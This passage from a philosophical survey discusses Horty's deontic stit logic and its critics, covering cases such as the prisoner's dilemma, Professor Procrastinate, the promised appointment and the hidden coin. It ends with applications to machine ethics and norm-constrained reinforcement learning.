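Jane and Tom each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. If both confess they get 1 each, but if both stay silent they get 3 each. Horty's model has to replace each pair of numbers with one. If that number is the sum, joint silence is worth 6, a single confession 5 and joint confession 2, so silence dominates for both of them and the dilemma disappears. Other numbers would not restore it, because if joint silence is best on a shared scale, then by Horty's result each suspect's silence is right given the other's.

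Bartha's remedy of agent-relative rankings, which groups could have too, would bring the dilemma back. Horty's proof would no longer apply, because a change that is better for Jane need not be better for the pair. A ranking could also be a preference ordering that leaves some histories unranked. With these rankings, the model could also represent contractarian theories, which base morality on agreement between people with different interests.

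A utilitarian could reply that Jane ought to give Tom's interests equal weight, and that the model is right to make the dilemma disappear. But that is an ethical claim, and a logic of obligation should at least be able to express the opposing view. Bartha goes too far, though, in suggesting that the model also rules out problems like the prisoner's dilemma. Ann and Ben share one scale of value, yet both can act rightly by the orthodox standard and still produce a worse outcome than they could have together.

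### Later choices and Professor Procrastinate

What an agent ought to do now may also depend on the agent's own later choices. Goldman (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, shows why we should not judge later acts one at a time. Suppose Jones can either go to a faculty meeting or meet a student. At the meeting, it would be better to vote for a language requirement than against it. With the student, it would be better to encourage seeking psychiatric help than to discourage it. If we compare each later act only with the alternatives Jones would have at that point, then she ought now to both vote for the requirement and encourage the student. She cannot do both, because they would happen at the same time.

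In the chapter *Strategic Oughts*, Horty (2001) instead compares whole plans, which he calls strategies. A strategy is a function from moments to actions available at those moments. He compares strategies relative to a field, the part of the tree whose choices are under consideration. An agent ought to see to it that A, relative to a field, when every optimal strategy in that field guarantees A.

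Horty applies this to an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Someone invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Nobody could do it better, and he has the time, but if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it.

| First choice | Later choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | writes | 10 |
| accepts | does not write | 0 |
| declines | writes anyway | 4 |
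| declines | does not write | 5 |

On a wide field, which includes the later choices, the only optimal strategy is to accept and then write, so Procrastinate ought to accept. Possibilists, who judge present actions by what the agent could go on to do, reach the same verdict. On a narrow field, which contains only the first choice, accepting might lead to an outcome worth 10 or 0, and declining to one worth 4 or 5. Neither choice dominates the other, so he is obligated neither to accept nor to decline.

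Actualists, who judge present actions by what the agent would go on to do, hold that Procrastinate ought to decline. Neither field gives that result. On the narrow field, he is gambling on his own later choice, but Pigozzi and van der Torre note that for the actualist this is no gamble, since it is part of the story that he will not write. Horty's tree cannot represent that fact at the first choice, because both histories that follow acceptance are still open. Goldman argues that people should take account of their moral limitations and sometimes choose the lesser act, but assumes outright that it is always determinate what would happen if an agent acted differently.

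There is also a logical obstacle. As Nair explains, actualists agree that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, since doing both would have the best outcome, but deny that he ought to accept. Horty's ought does not allow this combination within one field, because any strategy that guarantees both guarantees the acceptance. Horty suggests that the actualist's claim may be conditional: given that Procrastinate will not write, he ought to decline, since 5 is better than 0. Nair replies that possibilists accept this too, so it cannot be what the two sides disagree about.

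Horty does not say which field is the right one. With the narrow field, Procrastinate does not even have an obligation to avoid accepting and then not writing, because accepting is optimal and does not guarantee that he will write. Nair points out this odd consequence in a similar case about a badly behaved wedding guest. He proposes that the field contain the choices under the agent's present intentional control. If Procrastinate would write the review provided he now intended to accept and write it, the later choice belongs in the field and he ought to accept. If he would fail to write it even with that intention, only the first choice belongs there.

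This is a principled way to choose between the fields, but it does not fully reconcile Horty with the ethicists Nair draws on, who conclude that someone who lacks this control ought to decline. On Horty's definition, Procrastinate is only permitted to decline, because the history in which he writes the review is still possible and so declining does not dominate.

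## Whether dominance is enough when agents have probabilities or lack knowledge

The dominance ought does not depend on how likely each state is, because Horty thought probabilities for other people's choices were often unavailable or meaningless. Decision theorists speak of "risk" when a chooser has probabilities for the outcomes and of "uncertainty" when she has none. McNamara notes in a review of the book that Horty wanted a theory for uncertainty.

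### The promised appointment

McNamara doubts that such a theory can account for ordinary obligations. Suppose Jane has promised to meet someone and can get there only by driving. On the way she must cross a junction where Tom, in another car, could run a red light and kill her. With some invented values, the case looks like this:

| | Tom stops | Tom runs the light |
|---|---|---|
| Jane drives | 10 | 0 |
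| Jane stays at home | 4 | 4 |

Driving is worse than staying at home if Tom runs the light, so it does not dominate staying at home. Both actions are optimal, so Jane has no obligation to drive. Since most journeys involve junctions, and people can interfere with many other duties in the same way, McNamara concludes that there will be "far too few dominance oughts".

The values have the same structure as in the $5 gamble, where it seemed right that Jane had no obligation. But here Tom is very unlikely to run the light, and Horty's definition doesn't take that probability into account. Bartha's objection that the Meinong-Chisholm analysis leaves out the odds therefore applies to the dominance ought as well.

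McNamara accepts that Horty may be right about people who have no idea what others will do. But most drivers have some idea, even though they have no numerical probabilities. McNamara thinks they must rely on something stronger than dominance, or on something else altogether. Until someone works out what it is, McNamara argues, nobody can tell whether it builds on Horty's theory or bypasses it. McNamara adds that this is a problem for decision theory in general.

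Bentzen's idea of trust helps a little. In the table, running the light is a dominated action for Tom, because it is worse if Jane drives and no better if she stays at home. If Jane trusts him not to choose a dominated action, she can ignore the right-hand column, and then she ought to drive. But if running the light at an empty junction saves Tom a minute, making that outcome worth 4.1 instead of 4, stopping no longer dominates running the light. Jane then has no obligation either way, even if she trusts Tom. Trusting him also doesn't rule out accidents such as a burst tyre.

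### Adding probabilities

Bartha later treated Horty's logic as a rudimentary decision theory that one could strengthen. Any sound principle of choice should respect dominance, so other principles would add to Horty's obligations without removing any.

One such principle is maximin, which tells an agent to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Bartha applies it only when neither of two actions is at least as good as the other in Horty's ordering. Without that restriction, maximin would treat a bet that pays 10 or 5 as no better than a certain 5, because their worst outcomes are equal. Maximin needs no probabilities, and it implies that Jane ought to refuse the $5 gamble. But it gives a worse result at the junction, where Jane would have an obligation to stay at home and break her promise, because driving could lead to 0 and staying at home cannot lead to less than 4. Bartha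 uses maximin mainly to show how to build a stronger ought on Horty's, and does not endorse it.

Bartha's second addition is expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet on a fair coin is worth at least 9 if Jane wins and at least 2 if she loses, while refraining is worth 5. The exact values may depend on later events, but the bet has an expected value of at least 5.5, so she ought to take it. Bartha assigns probabilities only to the outcomes of well-understood chance mechanisms, such as coins and dice, and this version leaves out other agents. It is therefore compatible with Horty's doubts about the probabilities of free choices, but it can't be used to decide whether Jane ought to drive, because it leaves those choices out.

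Bartha also lets players choose at random in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose Jane and Tom each show one side of a coin, and Jane wins if the sides match. Neither heads nor tails dominates the other, but Bartha's "equilibrium ought" requires each player to show heads with probability one half. This version drops Horty's assumption that all agents share one scale of value.

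Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, go further and assign probabilities to anything the agent is unsure about, including what other people do. On their definition, Jane ought to see to it that A when A follows from every action that has the highest expected value according to her own beliefs. If she thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that Tom will run the light, driving has an expected value of 9.999 and staying at home has a value of 4, so she ought to drive.

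This gives Jane the obligation that McNamara thought was missing, but it has drawbacks. Horty's definitions use only the order of the values, whereas expected value also depends on how much worse one outcome is than another. Jane's obligations also depend on her beliefs, even unjustified ones. If she became convinced for no reason that every other driver was about to run a light, she would have an obligation to stay at home.

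Justification does matter in the example from the film *The Verdict* that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use to motivate their definition. An anaesthetist must decide whether to give a patient an anaesthetic that is deadly on a full stomach. The patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong, so she gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if the stomach is empty and −1 if it is full, and withholding it is worth 0. She thinks an empty stomach is nine times as likely as a full one, so giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Horty's ought requires her to withhold it, since the patient has eaten, but according to her beliefs she ought to give it, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think this is a good reason to excuse her.

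Even if we rank actions by expected value, it follows only that Jane ought to set out, not that she ought to keep her appointment, just as it follows only that the people on the pier ought to throw the rope. Changing how we rank actions cannot solve this problem alone. We would also have to include probability in what Jane ought to bring about, so that she ought to see to it that she will very probably arrive.

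### The hidden coin

An agent's lack of knowledge raises a separate difficulty. In the earlier coin bet, Tom placed the coin at the same moment as Jane bet on it. Now suppose he has already placed it and is hiding it under his hand. Jane might be choosing at either of two moments, one after Tom placed heads and one after he placed tails, and she cannot tell which. She knows something when it is true in every situation she cannot distinguish from her own.

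Horty devised three puzzles about this coin, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen set out as follows. They differ only in the value of refraining.

| Right bet | Wrong bet | Refraining | Result of adding knowledge to the 2001 ought | What seems right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Jane knows that she ought to bet | She may bet or refrain |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Jane does not know that she ought to refrain | She ought to refrain, and knows it |
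| 10 | 0 | 0 | Jane knows that she ought to win | She has no such duty, since she does not know how to win |

Suppose refraining is worth 5. If the coin shows heads, Tom has no choice left to make, so there is only one state, and betting on heads is the only optimal action. Jane therefore ought to bet on heads, which implies that she ought to bet. If the coin shows tails, she ought to bet on tails, which has the same implication. Since she ought to bet at both moments, she knows that she ought to bet, even though betting could leave her with nothing. She had no such obligation when Tom placed the coin as she bet, and it is hard to see why placing it a second earlier should matter if she still cannot see it.

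When refraining is worth 10, it guarantees her the best possible result. But if the coin shows heads, betting on heads is also worth 10, so both actions are optimal and it is not true that she ought to refrain. The same holds for betting on tails if the coin shows tails. Under the 2001 ought, she therefore has no reason to prefer the safe option to a bet that may lose.

When refraining is worth nothing, the only optimal action at each moment is the winning bet, so Jane knows that she ought to win. This does not help her, because she does not know which bet will win. She is able to win in the sense that Horty's book uses, since one of her available actions guarantees it. "Ought implies can" therefore holds in that sense, but fails if "can" means being able to do something knowingly.

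### Action types or two kinds of ought

To solve the puzzles, one has to consider how betting on heads would turn out at both moments. The 2001 model makes this difficult because an action is a set of histories through a single moment. Betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are two different actions, and nothing in the model connects them.

In *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (2017), Horty and Pacuit add action types to stit semantics. Opening a particular window at eight on Monday morning is a single action, while opening a window is a type that people can perform on many occasions. They use these types to define what an agent does knowingly and what she is able to do knowingly. Jane is able to win knowingly only if she has an available action type that she knows guarantees a win, and she has none when the coin is hidden. In a 2019 paper, Horty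 used action types to define an ought that takes account of an agent's knowledge. Under this ought, Jane has no obligation to bet when refraining is worth 5, and no obligation to win when refraining is worth nothing.

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, instead distinguish two kinds of ought. The objective ought is Horty's original one. For the subjective ought, one of Jane's actions is subjectively at least as good as another when it is at least as good at every moment she cannot distinguish from the actual one. In effect, this treats the positions of the hidden coin as extra states. Jane subjectively ought to bring about whatever follows, at all of those moments, from every action that no other action subjectively dominates.

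When refraining is worth 5, none of Jane's three actions dominates another, so she has no subjective obligation to bet. When it is worth 10, refraining dominates both bets, because each bet could lose, so she subjectively ought to refrain and knows it. When refraining is worth nothing, she has no subjective obligation to win, because neither bet wins at both moments, but she knows that she objectively ought to win. These cases show that neither the subjective ought nor the objective ought implies the other.

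Ramírez Abarca and Broersen make a small mistake in the 2019 version of this solution by listing refraining among the undominated actions even when it is worth 0. Betting on heads is worth 10 if the coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails, so by their definition it dominates refraining, which is worth 0 either way. Jane therefore subjectively ought to bet, though not on either side in particular. This result is sensible, since she loses nothing by betting, and she still has no obligation to win. The 2018 version of the puzzle avoids this problem because refraining is not an option.

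Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that Horty's solution works, but they object to action types on several grounds. They say that the new theory departs from the 2001 book, and that Horty has to attach knowledge to moments rather than to moment-history pairs, so agents cannot know which action they are performing. They also object to the requirement that moments an agent cannot tell apart must offer the same types of action, because they say no finite set of axioms can express it in Horty's language. One could reply that Jane has not yet chosen while she is deliberating, so she should not already know what she does, and that Horty has a separate operator for doing something knowingly. The objection about axioms matters to anyone who wants to automate the logic, but it is not a reason to think Horty's verdicts are wrong.

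A later paper, *Doing without action types* (2021), supports the claim that types are unnecessary. It shows that a standard stit logic with knowledge can simulate analyses of knowing ability that use action types. Types might still be the more natural way to describe what Jane does when she "bets on heads".

The alternative also has an odd consequence, because Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assume that agents know only what their own actions guarantee. Jane's action cannot guarantee that Tom stops at the light, so she can never know, as she sets out, that he will. Her subjective obligations at the junction are therefore the same as her dominance obligations, and she may stay at home. This is one reason to add beliefs, as Ramírez Abarca and Broersen did in 2021.

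But their belief-based ought can conflict with the subjective one. In a variation on the anaesthetist case, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1 if the patient's stomach is empty, and both are worth 0 if it is full. Giving it is never worse and might be better, so she subjectively ought to give it. Yet the belief-based ought can require her to withhold it, because it weighs each action's outcomes by how likely they are given that she performs it. Suppose she thinks a full stomach is 90% likely if she gives the anaesthetic but only 10% likely if she withholds it. Giving it then has an expected value of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and withholding it 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. But what she does now cannot change what the patient ate earlier. Bartha's expected-value version avoids this result because it always respects dominance.

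### Axioms and logics without values

Logicians have also tried to capture Horty's ought in a set of axioms, and Murakami published one such system in 2004. A 2019 paper by Ramírez Abarca and Broersen presents a system that covers action, knowledge, and both objective and subjective oughts. One of its axioms is that, at any moment, it is settled whether an agent objectively ought to do something. This holds for the dominance ought but not for the orthodox ought.

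Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that the system is sound and complete, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas true in every model of a certain kind. However, the models in their completeness proof can give each history two values, one for objective oughts and one for subjective oughts. They admit that they have no philosophical reason for this. They distinguish the two oughts by what the agent knows, and their solutions to the puzzles need only one value for each history. In their 2021 logic with beliefs, they allow three values.

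Other logicians have kept Horty's treatment of action but dropped the values. Van Berkel and Lyon did this in the logic of ideal choices described earlier, and again in a separate study that distinguishes and formalises ten principles philosophers have expressed as "ought implies can". They think Horty's utilitarian models make it cumbersome to represent so many principles.

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, use a similar approach for legal duties. Their models specify which of an agent's actions are allowed at each moment, and the agent ought to perform one of them. With operators for "next" and "until", they can represent a borrower's duty to pay interest until the loan is repaid, or a buyer's power to create new duties by accepting an offer. They prove that their logic is sound, complete and decidable, so an algorithm can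 determine whether any formula is valid. As with the dominance ought, what an agent ought to do at a moment does not depend on what others do at that moment.

These logics avoid the problem of the promised appointment, since one can specify that Jane is allowed only to drive. But they do not explain why she ought to drive, and Horty's values and dominance ordering were meant to explain where obligations come from.

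### Uses in machine ethics

Computer scientists have used Horty's logic to reason about what machines ought to do. In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello developed a proof system for the version that Murakami had axiomatised. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen recount that the three used Athena, an interactive theorem prover, to show that a computer could carry out this kind of reasoning, with the aim of building ethical robots.

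Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply an expected-value version of Horty's ought to agents that learn from rewards. They describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. They translate this into a stit model by unrolling it into a tree, where each visit to a state becomes a separate moment and each complete run becomes a history. The actions with the highest expected value in the tree are those that an optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions, would select. The agent ought to see to whatever holds when it follows an optimal policy. An obligation can therefore be to reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.5, for example, without requiring guaranteed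 success. In this framework, Jane could have an obligation to make it very probable that she arrives.

Makarova and Abbas separate an agent's task from the norms that constrain it. A home-care robot might earn rewards for finishing jobs quickly, while a norm requires it to serve breakfast after the shower. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the robot's policy to increase the reward while satisfying the norm. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall, and illustrate it on sample decision processes. Because they treat all other agents as part of a random environment, their method requires the probabilities that Horty distrusted.
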